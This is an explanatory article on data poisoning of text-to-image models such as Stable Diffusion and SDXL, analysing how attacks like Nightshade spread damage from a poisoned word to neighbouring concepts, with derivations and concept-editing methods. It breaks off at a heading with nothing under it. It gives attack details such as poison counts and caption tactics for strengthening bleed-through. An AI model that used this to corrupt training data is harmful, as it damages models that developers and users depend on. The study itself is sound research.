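# How poisoning one concept in a text-to-image model affects other concepts

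## How does a text-to-image model learn what a word looks like?

A text-to-image model is a program, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or DALL-E, that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Developers train these models on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images, many of them from the open web, so anyone who posts pictures online may contribute to the training data. In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately adds corrupted image-caption pairs to this data so that the trained model draws the wrong thing. The attacker usually targets a concept, which is a word or short phrase that names an object or a style, such as "dog" or "cubism".

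Poisoning one concept can also damage others. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, researchers at the University of Chicago also got wrong pictures for related words they hadn't attacked. When they attacked hundreds of concepts at once, they got unusable pictures for prompts of every kind. To understand how that could happen, we need to know how the model connects words to pictures.

### One photograph and its caption

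*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design used in Stable Diffusion and most of the models in these experiments. Suppose the training set includes a photograph of a dog with the caption "a dog running in snow".

An image encoder first compresses the photograph into a smaller grid of numbers called the latent. The encoder is one half of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress images this way and to rebuild them from their latents. If the photograph measures 512 by 512 pixels and the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, the latent is a 64 by 64 grid with a few numbers in each cell. The rest of the training uses the latent instead of the pixels.

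Meanwhile a text encoder turns the caption into a text embedding, which is also made of numbers, with one list for each token (a word or piece of a word). Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes its text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks for images and text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs. For each batch of N pairs, the training raised the similarity between the embeddings of the N true pairings and lowered it for the N² − N false ones. As a result, words that go with similar pictures, such as "puppy" and "dog", tend to get similar embeddings. Later models use larger embeddings. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) reports 768 numbers per token for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 1,024 for version 2 and 2,048 for SDXL, which joins the outputs of two text encoders.

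Then comes the diffusion step. The training program picks a noise level at random and adds that much random noise to the latent. Another network, the denoiser, receives the noisy latent, the noise level and the text embedding, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the denoiser to reduce the average squared error:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

Here ε is the noise, z_t the latent at noise level t, τ(y) the embedding of caption y, and ε_θ the denoiser's prediction. When the noise is light, the denoiser can predict it mostly from the latent. When the noise is heavy, little of the dog remains in the latent, and the caption becomes the best clue to the original image. The denoiser therefore improves by learning whatever regularly appears in training images captioned with the word "dog", even if those captions are wrong, because the formula doesn't test their accuracy.

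To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser many times, supplying the prompt's embedding at each step. The VAE's decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels.

The text steers the denoiser through its cross-attention layers. Each location in the latent yields a vector called a query (Q), and each token of the caption yields a key (K) and a value (V). The layer computes

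softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of the vectors. In words, the layer compares the query at each location with every key, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and passes on a mixture of the values in those proportions. A location where a dog is taking shape may draw mostly on "dog", and one beneath it on "snow". The keys and values are the text embedding multiplied by two matrices, and training adjusts the entries of both. Every word in the vocabulary passes through the same matrices. There is no separate compartment for "dog".

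Developers normally train only the denoiser and keep the VAE and the text encoder frozen, or unchanged. Rombach and colleagues did train their text encoder together with the denoiser, but Stable Diffusion uses ready-made encoders, and *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats both parts as fixed throughout its study of poisoning. The Microsoft Lens Team (2026), in *Lens*, also froze the VAE and the language encoder of a newer model, whose denoiser replaces Stable Diffusion's U-Net with a stack of transformer blocks that process text and image features together. Freezing matters for poisoning because bad pairs can then change how the denoiser responds to the text embedding of "dog", but not the embedding itself.

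### Poisoned pairs

In a dirty-label poison pair, the image visibly doesn't match the caption. Ding and colleagues give the example of a picture of a chandelier captioned "bird". Here "bird" is the poisoned concept, and "chandelier" is the destination concept, which the attacker wants the model to produce when asked for a bird. In a clean-label pair, the image shows a bird and the caption is "bird", but the attacker has altered the image slightly so that the image encoder gives it a latent like a chandelier's. A person sees nothing wrong with this pair. The denoiser works only on latents, so both kinds of pair train it in much the same way.

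Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) built *Nightshade*, the best-known clean-label attack on text-to-image models, and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. They offer it as a way to deter companies from training on artists' work without consent. Nightshade aims to corrupt an everyday word in a general-purpose model for all its users. In the standard example, the attacker poisons "dog" with "cat" as the destination, and "a dog running in snow" then produces a cat. About 100 poison images were enough in their tests, while plain dirty-label poison required 500 to 1,000. They explain the small number partly by what they call concept sparsity, meaning that even an enormous training set may contain little about any one thing. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned images, "dog" accounts for about 0.1% of the pairs, and more than 92% of nouns account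 for less than 0.04% each. The other part of the explanation is that the poison images all change the denoiser in the same direction, while ordinary dog pictures differ so much that their effects partly cancel out.

An attack can work with only 100 poison pairs largely because of the training scenario. Sparsity alone is not enough, since 0.1% of 600 million is still 600,000 pairs. In continued training, also called fine-tuning, a developer updates an already trained model on new data. Shan and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd this way, mixing the poison into 100,000 clean pairs (their appendix says 50,000). With 100 poison pairs, the poison share, meaning the percentage of all pairs in the run that are poison, is then 0.1% or 0.2%. If "dog" was as common in that sample as in LAION-Aesthetic, the run contained at most 100 clean dog pairs, no more than the number of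 poison pairs. The result is still striking because the models had already been trained on an average of 986,000 clean samples per concept. But poisoning this run is different from adding 100 images to a training run of a billion.

Shan and colleagues also trained models from scratch, starting with an untrained denoiser and using a million image-text pairs. Each model took eight days to train on one graphics processor. In these models, the amount of poison needed for a successful attack was proportional to the amount of clean data on the same subject, at about 2% of it. If that proportion held for a concept with 600,000 related pairs, the attacker would need about 12,000 images.

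The attack also changes the model's cross-attention. Shan and colleagues mapped the attention weights for the word "hat" in a clean Stable Diffusion 2 model and in a copy trained on 200 poison samples. The weights outlined a hat in the clean model and a banana, the destination concept, in the poisoned one.

Newer training practice weakens dirty-label poison in particular. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, wrote all the captions for *Lens*, averaging about 109 words each, so a false caption on a web page would never reach the training run. Clean-label poison does not depend on a false caption. When Shan and colleagues replaced every caption with one from BLIP, an automatic captioning model, the new captions often still named the poisoned concept, and Nightshade's success rate fell by less than 6%.

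### Measuring closeness and damage

Whether "puppy" counts as close to "dog" depends on how one compares their text embeddings. The L2 distance between embeddings u and v is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of (uᵢ − vᵢ)². Cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), depends only on the angle between them and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1 and an L2 distance of 5. For vectors of length 1, the two measures rank pairs identically because the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine.

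CLIP scales its vectors to length 1 before comparing text with images. Shan and colleagues call two concepts related if the L2 distance between their vectors is under 4.8, a cutoff based on distances between synonyms. Two vectors of length 1 can never be more than 2 apart, so the researchers evidently did not scale theirs when comparing words. Their distances therefore depend partly on vector length, and the cutoff should be measured again before it is used with a different text encoder.

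Three other measures describe the images that come out.

**CLIP score** is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embedding of an image and its embedding of a text. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) found that it ranges in practice from about 0 to 0.4, and multiplied it by 2.5 to stretch the range to about 0 to 1. Shan and colleagues appear to use the unmultiplied score, which is 0.33 for unpoisoned SDXL and 0.20 for a model that outputs random noise, so a difference of a few hundredths is large.

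**FID**, the Fréchet inception distance, compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones, and lower is better. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, defined it by running both sets through an image classifier and comparing the mean (m) and covariance (C) of the resulting features with those of the real images (m_w, C_w):

FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^½)

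FID is a rough guide to image quality. Podell and colleagues found that SDXL had the worst FID of three generations of Stable Diffusion, although human judges clearly preferred its pictures. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 more denoising steps, which generally improved its images by a measure of human preference. FID also improved when they compared the images with collections of faces, but it got worse when they used COCO, the varied photo collection that Shan and colleagues also used. FID values are also hard to compare across studies. Heusel and colleagues show generated faces at FIDs from 3 to 500, while Shan and colleagues report 15.0 for unpoisoned SDXL and only 49.4 for random noise, which looks low. A small rise in FID after poisoning is therefore weak evidence that the images got worse, and a large rise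 is stronger evidence if the CLIP score also falls.

**Attack success rate** is the share of images that fail to show what the prompt named. Shan and colleagues generated 1,000 images from a prompt such as "a photo of a dog" and used CLIP to assign each one to the best-fitting of 91 objects or 30 styles. Any answer except "dog" counted as a success for the attacker, and unpoisoned models scored under 8%. They also asked 185 people how accurately the prompt described each image. Under both measures, a clear picture of a cat and an unrecognisable smear count as successes, so the rate alone does not show whether the poison replaced the concept with another or made the images unrecognisable.

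### Three outcomes of an attack

In the narrowest outcome, only the poisoned concept changes. "Dog" gives cats, and a user can get around the problem by typing "puppy".

If "puppy" produces cats too, the damage has reached a concept for which nobody added poison. Such damage to concepts related to the poisoned one is called bleed-through. Podell and colleagues use a similar name, "concept bleeding", for a fault unrelated to poisoning, in which details of one object appear on another in the same picture. For example, an orange sweater may come with orange sunglasses.

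In general collapse, the model stops producing usable images for prompts of all kinds, whether or not they relate to the poison. Evidence for it has to come from prompts far from anything the attacker touched, because poisoning "dog" can bleed through to "puppy" without the whole model collapsing. Ding and colleagues call general collapse "model implosion", partly to distinguish it from "model collapse", an established term for what happens when models train repeatedly on their own output.

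Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, produced model collapse in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They fine-tuned the model on real images, had it generate a new set, fine-tuned a fresh copy on that set, and repeated the process. Image quality began to decline in the third round, and the images were unrecognisable two or three rounds later. Each round's flaws carried over into the next, without an attacker tampering with the images or captions. General collapse, by contrast, requires corrupted image-caption pairs from outside, and Ding and colleagues report that it sets in after a single round of training.

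## Does poisoning "dog" also change "puppy" and "husky"?

It does, at least in SDXL. When Shan and colleagues poisoned "dog" with 200 Nightshade images, the model also drew the wrong thing for "puppy" and "husky". Shan's 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem*, presents the same example with the same number of poison images, so it does not count as a second test.

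To measure how far the damage reaches, Shan and colleagues sorted 2,000 concepts into five bands by the L2 distance between each concept's text embedding and that of the poisoned concept. They then generated images for each band using models poisoned with 100, 200 or 300 images, and calculated the attack success rate, or share of wrong images.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | Wrong images, 100 poison images | Wrong images, 200 poison images | Wrong images, 300 poison images |
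|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the poisoned concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Above 0, up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| Above 3, up to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| Above 6, up to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Above 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

After training on 200 poison images, the model got the closest concepts wrong almost as often as the poisoned one. About four in five images were wrong for concepts 3 to 6 units away, and about one in three for concepts 6 to 9 units away. Beyond 9 units, 5% were wrong, which doesn't indicate damage because unpoisoned models get up to 8% wrong.

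Going from 200 to 300 images raised the rate by one point for the poisoned concept and by 19 points for concepts 6 to 9 units away. An attacker who only wants to spoil "dog" could therefore stop at 200 images, since more would mostly damage other words.

### Adding up the damage

The more distant bands have lower rates but contain many more concepts. To compare them, suppose a user asks the model with 200 poison images for one picture of each of the 2,000 concepts. Some pictures would be wrong even without poison, so we can take the 5% in the outermost band as the normal failure rate and subtract it from the other rates. Multiplying each result by the number of concepts in the band gives the expected number of extra wrong pictures:

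- poisoned concept: 1 × (0.96 − 0.05) = 0.9
- up to 3 units: 5 × (0.94 − 0.05) = 4.5
- 3 to 6 units: 13 × (0.79 − 0.05) = 9.6
- 6 to 9 units: 52 × (0.36 − 0.05) = 16.1

The total is 31.1, so one attack on one word does about as much damage as completely corrupting 31 concepts. About half of that damage is in the band from 6 to 9 units, where most pictures are still correct. The same calculation gives about 22 concepts for 100 poison images and 42 for 300.

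Shan and colleagues count concepts as related if they are within 4.8 units of each other. By that cutoff, at least half of the damage from an attack with 200 images falls on unrelated words. A prompt more than 4.8 units from a poisoned concept may still be close enough for the poisoning to affect it.

Raising the assumed normal failure rate from 5% to 8% lowers the total only from 31 to 29. The total depends much more on the assumption that the outermost band is undamaged, because each percentage point of damage there would add 19 concepts. The rise from 5% to 6% in that band at 300 images could be damage of that size, or it could be mostly rounding. The calculation also gives every concept equal weight, although users ask for some far more often than others.

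### How the images were scored and captioned

The results for the closest neighbours are somewhat uncertain because Shan and colleagues do not explain how they scored words outside the classifier's lists of 91 objects and 30 styles. If "puppy" was missing from the lists and only the answer "puppy" counted as correct, every picture of a puppy would have failed, even from an unpoisoned model. They can't have scored missing words this way in general, because most of the 1,929 concepts in the outermost band must have been missing from the lists, and only 5% of their images failed.

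The researchers may have added the missing words to the list. With both "puppy" and "dog" as options, CLIP might have labelled a good picture of a puppy "dog", and the score would count that as a success for the attacker. The normal failure rate for close neighbours could then be well above 5%, which would make the total of 31 too high. For example, if an unpoisoned model already failed on 20% of images in the band from 6 to 9 units, the total would drop to 23. Scores for an unpoisoned SDXL in each band would show the actual normal failure rates.

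Confusion between similar labels cannot explain the whole pattern, however. It should be about the same no matter how many poison images the model has seen, but the rates in the inner bands kept rising as the researchers added poison. The rise between 100 and 300 images alone amounts to about 21 fully corrupted concepts, whatever normal failure rate is assumed.

Another problem is that the captions may poison related words directly. Nightshade uses natural captions that are close in meaning to the poisoned concept. By default they contain the poisoned word, but they may contain other words too. The caption "a dog with her puppy" would attach the altered image to both "dog" and "puppy", so part of the damage to "puppy" would come directly from the poison rather than spreading from "dog".

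When Shan and colleagues drew captions from a wider range of related text instead of requiring the exact word, the share of wrong images in the band from 3 to 6 units rose from 79% to 90%. They present this as a way for an attacker to strengthen bleed-through. The comparison does not show how much of the original 79% came from captions that happened to name a neighbour. Measuring that would require poison captions that name only the poisoned concept.

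### A test with one fixed caption

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) used such captions in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*. They worked mainly at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, independently of the Chicago group and at about the same time. In each set of runs, they gave every poison image the same caption, either "a photo of a cat" or "a photo of a dog", so no caption named a neighbour.

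Wu and colleagues had a different aim from Nightshade's. They studied an attacker who controls the fine-tuning and wants a model that produces offensive images for one innocent prompt but normal images otherwise, so that a company will adopt it without noticing. This attacker doesn't want the poisoning to affect other prompts, and Wu and colleagues call such bleed-through a "side effect".

They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on 5, 10, 20 or 50 images, all resembling one of four hateful memes, and used 20 for their main tests. Training went through the set 40 times, so with 20 images the model processed 800 examples, counting repeats. The basic attack included no clean images, so its poison share was 100%, while 200 poison images made up at most 0.4% of the training data in Shan and colleagues' runs.

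The damage spread to other concepts despite the fixed caption. After the researchers poisoned "cat", the prompt "a photo of a dog" also produced images resembling the offensive meme, and poisoning "dog" affected "cat" in the same way. Prompts for "airplane" and "truck" also produced images resembling the meme, although the researchers had expected these concepts to be too different from a cat to be affected.

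To explain this, Wu and colleagues measured how similar the concepts looked to the model before the attack. They had the unpoisoned model generate 100 images for each prompt, and used BLIP's image encoder to turn each image into an embedding. They then calculated the cosine similarity for every pairing of an image from one prompt with an image from the other, and took the average:

S(q, p) = (1 / (n_q n_p)) Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(E(xᵢ), E(yⱼ))

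Here p is the poisoned prompt and q is the prompt being tested. Their images are xᵢ and yⱼ, the numbers of images are n_q and n_p, and E is the encoder. With 100 images for each prompt, S is an average over 10,000 pairs. Shan and colleagues compute their distances without images.

Of the concepts tested against "cat", "truck" was the least similar, at 60.49%. Wu and colleagues consider even this fairly high, and suggest that it explains why all the tested prompts were affected. But a score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how the encoder scores other pairs of ordinary photographs. The ranking is more informative, because for both poisoned concepts and all four memes, the less similar a concept was to the poisoned one, the less its images resembled the meme.

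That agrees with the distance bands in SDXL, but each run had only three untouched concepts, which would fall into any given order by chance one time in six. Repeating the test with other memes adds less evidence than it seems to, because the concepts were the same each time.

All the prompts began with "a photo of a", as did the poison captions. Training may have changed the model's response to those words as well as to "cat", which could account for some of the damage to "airplane" and "truck".

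Wu and colleagues also used FID on 2,000 COCO captions to look for wider damage. The unpoisoned model scored 40.4. With 20 poison images, the worst of the four memes raised the score to 91.9. In one series of runs, FID rose from 46.8 with 5 poison images to 160.3 with 50. Increases this large suggest that the attack changed many pictures unrelated to cats. FID cannot show whether those pictures became unusable or just took on some of the meme's appearance.

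FID can also miss bleed-through. Poisoning a concept that already described the meme well took only five images, and FID stayed between 40.3 and 44.2, but features of the meme still appeared in pictures of related concepts.

### What a few clean images change

Wu and colleagues then tried to contain the damage by adding a single clean image of a dog to the 20 images used to poison "cat". With that image added, "a photo of a dog" produced dogs again, while "a photo of a cat" still produced the offensive image. "Airplane" and "truck" also recovered, even without clean images of their own. In the worst case, FID fell from 91.9 to 49.4, close to the unpoisoned model's 40.4.

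The choice of clean image mattered. Another run added ten images captioned as a cartoon automobile, which is much less similar to a cat than a dog is. This did not protect "dog", whose images still had a cosine similarity of 80.16% to the meme, almost as high as the 81.19% for "cat". The automobile captions used the same opening words as the poison captions, so if the damage had reached "dog" mainly through those words, ten clean examples should have helped. The result instead suggests a connection between "dog" and "cat" themselves. The recovery of "airplane" and "truck" after a single dog picture could still be due to the shared wording.

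These runs help explain why Wu and colleagues saw damage to trucks while Shan and colleagues found almost none beyond 9 units. A training set of only poison has no examples that would help the model keep the meanings of its other words. Shan and colleagues' runs included tens of thousands of clean pairs that did help, and the damage stayed closer to the poisoned word. The two experiments also differed in model, learning rate and destination, so the amount of clean data may not be the only reason. Wu and colleagues repeated their attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 with similar success on the poisoned prompt, but they analysed the effect of similarity only in version 2.

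### Prompts unrelated to the poison

Ding and colleagues, from the Chicago group, tested how poisoning a single concept affected a much larger set of other words. In one 2024 example, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 20,000 pairs, including 200 poisoned pairs that linked "fish" with bicycles. The prompt "a photo of bird" still produced a bird, and the cross-attention map for "bird" still outlined it. When the poison instead linked "bird" with chandeliers, the same prompt and random seed produced a chandelier.

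They also trained five copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each with a different poisoned concept and a poison share of 1%, and tested all five on the same 500 untouched concepts. They measured generation accuracy, which is the share of images with a CLIP score above 0.236. They chose that threshold because 90% of images from an unpoisoned model pass it. Accuracy averaged 0.832 on the untouched concepts, with a standard deviation of 0.018, and 0.116 on the poisoned ones.

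The models drew the wrong thing for the poisoned concepts, but the images were still well made. About 92% of them passed a separate test of visual quality, compared with 89% for the untouched concepts.

The influence on other concepts, which Ding and colleagues describe as minimal, was small but probably not zero. Their unpoisoned model scored 0.90, so the poisoned models lost about 7 percentage points on words that nobody had attacked, equivalent to failing completely on about 34 of 500 concepts. The five models differed little from one another, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the comparison is fair only if the unpoisoned model was otherwise trained similarly.

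Bleed-through like that measured in SDXL would explain only part of this loss. In that experiment, 200 poison images caused about 30 extra failures among the 1,999 other concepts, or 1.5%. The two studies used different models, word lists, poison shares and scoring methods. An image that matches its prompt slightly less well can fall below the CLIP threshold even though a classifier would still name its subject correctly.

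An average over 500 mostly unrelated words is also a poor way to detect bleed-through. If a poisoned concept had five close neighbours in the set and every picture of them was wrong, the average would fall by only one percentage point. The average could therefore be 0.832 even if "puppy" and "husky" were severely damaged. It does show that poisoning one concept, at a poison share of 1%, leaves most of the model's vocabulary usable.

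## Why would training on one word change its neighbours?

Training on "dog" can change "puppy" because every prompt passes through the same key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers. If poisoned pairs change these matrices so that "dog" gives a cat, the output for other words changes too. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, and that their key and value matrices hold only 2.2% of the denoiser's parameters.

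### One training step in a linear model

A much simplified model shows how large the side effect should be. Suppose that the whole denoiser is a single matrix W, that each prompt is a single vector e, and that the product We lists the visual features of the picture. The attacker wants "dog" to produce v, the features of a cat. A training step of size η that reduces the squared error changes the matrix by

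ΔW = η(v − We)eᵀ

Another prompt, with embedding e′, goes through the same matrix, so its features change by

ΔW e′ = η(v − We)(e · e′)

The dot product e · e′ is a single number, which equals the cosine similarity if both vectors have length 1. The other prompt therefore moves in the same direction as "dog", by a distance proportional to this number.

The table gives the change as a percentage of the original gap between dog and cat features. With η = 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the remaining error for "dog".

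| Cosine with "dog" | After 1 step | After 10 steps | Once "dog" fully gives cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ("dog" itself) | 10% | 65% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 59% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 7% | 10% |

The other prompts move by the difference between a cat and a dog rather than towards a cat itself, so if "puppy" has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with "dog", it should end up as something close to a kitten. A longer embedding moves further than a shorter one at the same angle to "dog".

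### How clean training pulls a neighbour back

Now suppose the training data also contains correct pictures of puppies. To keep the arithmetic short, let each step remove the whole error for its own prompt (η = 1). A poison step moves "dog" by 100% and "puppy" by 90%. A clean step on "puppy" returns it to 0%, but also pulls "dog" back by 0.9 × 90% = 81%, to 19%. The next poison step returns "dog" to 100% and moves "puppy" to 73%.

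Each further round multiplies the damage to "puppy" by 0.9², or 0.81, so about 11% remains after ten rounds. For a word with a cosine of 0.5, each round multiplies the damage by 0.25, and only 3% remains after two. The model can eventually learn that "dog" means cat and "puppy" means puppy, but it needs many more clean examples to separate close neighbours than distant ones.

Clean data on other subjects does much less to repair the poisoned word than clean data on the word itself. Shan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 images and then continued training on 200,000 randomly chosen clean pairs. The attack still succeeded 84% of the time. A sample of that size contains only about 200 pairs that name a concept as common as "dog" is in LAION-Aesthetic.

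### The overlap between unrelated prompts

Real prompts may rarely have a cosine as low as 0.1, because CLIP's text embeddings share a large component. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) found that the embeddings of COCO captions, before being scaled to length 1, form a shell centred well away from zero. The average vector m is 1.03 times as long as the vector of standard deviations σ.

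From that ratio we can estimate the overlap between two unrelated captions. Each embedding is m plus a deviation of its own. The deviations of unrelated captions cancel on average, which leaves a dot product of ‖m‖², while the average squared length is ‖m‖² + ‖σ‖². The typical cosine is therefore about

1.03² / (1 + 1.03²) ≈ 0.51

Other measurements also show a large overlap, but its size varies. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports an average cosine of about 0.3 between COCO captions, which falls to zero after subtracting the mean. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) reports 0.70 to 0.90 between prompts. Wording may explain part of this difference, since prompts built from one template have more in common than varied captions. *When Text and Images Don't Mix* (2024) found that text embeddings also cluster together in BLIP, so the overlap isn't unique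 to CLIP.

With a cosine of 0.5, the linear model predicts that poisoning "dog" shifts even "truck" by half the distance from dog to cat. This resembles Wu and colleagues' result from training on poison alone, but it doesn't fit SDXL, where Shan and colleagues found almost no damage to the most distant concepts.

Clean training on unrelated concepts can explain the difference. Suppose "puppy" has a cosine of 0.9 with "dog", and every other pair of concepts has a cosine of 0.5. Training makes the smallest change to W that gets the model to draw cats for "dog" and correct pictures for n clean concepts. "Puppy" and "truck" do not appear in the training data. The shift in the model's output for "truck" is then 0.5 / (1 + 0.5n) times the shift for "dog".

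| Clean unrelated concepts in training | Change in "puppy" | Change in "truck" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% |
| 1 | 87% | 33% |
| 10 | 82% | 8% |
| 100 | 80% | 1% |

The clean concepts keep damage from spreading through the shared component, but not through whatever else "dog" and "puppy" have in common, so bleed-through to "puppy" barely falls. The calculation also helps explain why one clean picture of a dog reduced the damage to trucks in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, although the recovery there was more complete than the drop from 50% to 33% here.

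These cosines describe whole captions, but Stable Diffusion works with separate tokens. *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation* (2024) found that the whole-prompt embedding correlated strongly with the token embeddings after the fifth position but hardly at all with the earlier ones. The 0.5 figure is therefore only a rough guide to the overlap inside the denoiser.

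For some tokens the overlap is exact. CLIP's text encoder processes a prompt from left to right, so a token's embedding depends only on that token and the ones before it. The marker that opens each prompt therefore always has the same embedding, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPEED*. For the same reason, the words "a photo of a" have the same embeddings in all prompts that begin with them, including the poison captions and test prompts of Wu and colleagues.

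This exact overlap may matter less than it seems. Li and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 to remove Van Gogh's style, then used FID to compare images in four other painters' styles from before and after the edit. Protecting the opening marker and the empty prompt lowered the average FID only from 50.4 to 48.2.

### Changing the matrices without any training images

Methods that edit cross-attention directly provide a cleaner test of the mechanism. They change nothing except the key and value matrices and use no training images, so any side effects must come from the matrices. Orgad and colleagues introduced one such method, called TIME, to change a model's default assumptions. For example, it can make "a pack of roses" give the result of "a pack of blue roses". It finds the new matrix W′ that minimises

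Σᵢ ‖W′cᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

where the cᵢ are the token embeddings of the original prompt and the vᵢ are the outputs it should now have. The second term keeps the new matrix close to the old one. The equation has an exact solution, which is why researchers call this closed-form editing. For a single embedding e of length 1 and a desired output v, the solution changes another prompt's output by

(v − We)(e · e′) / (1 + λ)

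This is the formula for the training step again, with η = 1/(1 + λ).

Orgad and colleagues tested 104 edits one at a time. When they turned "a dog" into "a green dog", for instance, they wanted puppies and bulldogs to turn green but not cats or wolves. They made 24 images for each prompt and used CLIP to classify them. The desired change appeared in 69% of images for the related prompts, up from 12% before editing. Some of those prompts contained the edited word, as in "an angry dog", so the 69% partly measures the edit itself rather than its spread to other words.

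The results for prompts that the edit should not have affected are better evidence. Their images were correct 90% of the time before editing and 68% afterwards. FID and CLIP score on general COCO captions hardly changed, so the damage was mostly limited to related concepts. Similarly, when Orgad and colleagues edited professions to balance the genders, making more software developers female also made more CEOs female.

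A larger λ reduces this spread by weakening the edit everywhere. On a small validation set, raising λ from 0.1 to 100,000 increased the share of correct images from 65% to 75% for prompts that should not change. The share of related prompts that changed as intended fell from 68% to 33%. The term penalises all changes to the matrix equally, so it weakens the edit for a puppy that should turn green as well as for a cat that shouldn't.

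Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, therefore added a term for each concept they wanted to protect. Their method, UCE, minimises

Σ_E ‖W′cᵢ − vᵢ‖² + Σ_P ‖W′cⱼ − Wcⱼ‖²

where E is the set of concepts to edit and P the set to protect. Each protected concept works like a clean example in the linear model, because the equation penalises any change to its output. When Gandikota and colleagues removed the styles of 10 artists, protecting at least 500 others almost eliminated the effect on artists who were in neither set. Protection therefore extends to concepts that nobody listed, as the calculation for "truck" suggests.

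UCE's solution is still a compromise between the two sums. Li and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that this compromise always leaves some error in the protected concepts. In their tests, the damage grew as they erased more celebrities. They also measured interference directly using "prior shift", the squared change in another concept's output when the edit includes no protection. When the edit erases only one concept, prior shift is proportional to the square of the dot product between that concept's embedding and the other concept's, so it ranks neighbours by the same overlap that appears in the linear model.

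SPEED, their own method, avoids the compromise by allowing only changes at right angles to every protected embedding. The dot product is then zero, so the protected outputs do not change. But an embedding with 768 numbers has only 768 independent directions, and each protected concept generally uses up one. With too many protected concepts, the method has to approximate, which damages them. Li and colleagues therefore protected only the concepts with an above-average prior shift. In the Van Gogh test, this lowered the change in the other painters' styles from 48.2 to 38.0.

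The problem remains in newer work. *Empty SPACE* (2026) sets many of the matrix's entries to zero but still includes a term for concepts to preserve. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that closed-form methods differ in how well they isolate a concept without harming unrelated features.

### What the linear model leaves out

The percentages in the linear model are not failure rates. In a real denoiser, the keys pass through a softmax, and many more layers process the result. A moderate change in features may leave a truck recognisable, while a slightly larger one may turn a puppy into a kitten. Gandikota and colleagues found such tolerance when they erased one object at a time, such as a church or a parachute, without listing any others for protection. A classifier recognised the erased objects in 2.6% of images, down from 78.2%, but its accuracy on the other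 objects did not fall.

The linear model also treats the output as a function of the text alone, but a real layer's output depends on the partly formed image too. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) makes this distinction and bases its edits on activity recorded while the model removes noise, rather than on text embeddings. Two prompts could therefore interfere more or less than we would expect from their embeddings.

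Poisoning can also change more of the model than an edit does, because ordinary training adjusts the rest of the denoiser along with the key and value matrices. This includes layers that draw fur or legs for many animals. Damage could spread through those layers between things that look alike, even if their names have little overlap. The editing experiments show that changes to cross-attention are enough to cause bleed-through, but they can't show how much of the damage in a poisoned model comes from those changes.

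Finally, the derivation assumes a frozen text encoder. If developers train it too, the embeddings change, and e · e′ is no longer fixed. Orgad and colleagues tried to make their edits by training the text encoder instead of changing the matrices. For prompts that the edit should not have affected, 47% of images were correct in the best-balanced of seven settings, compared with 65% for TIME on the same validation set. The images from the trained encoder were also often incoherent. The training ran for 4,000 steps at a high learning rate with no clean examples, so gentler training might do less damage.

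## How well does text-embedding distance predict the spread?

On average, damage falls as embedding distance increases, as the distance bands in SDXL showed. Shan and colleagues report only the average for each band, with no correlation across individual pairs of concepts, so their results don't show whether distance can predict the damage to a particular prompt.

After 200 poison images, the model got 36% of its pictures wrong for the 52 concepts that were 6 to 9 units from the poisoned one. Each concept may have failed about 36% of the time, but the average would be the same if 18 of them failed 95% of the time and the other 34 failed 5% of the time, like undamaged concepts. In that case, a user could learn almost nothing from distance about whether a particular concept in this range still worked.

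The outermost band's average could hide even more, since ten complete failures among its 1,929 concepts would raise it by only half a percentage point.

### Where the cutoff of 4.8 comes from

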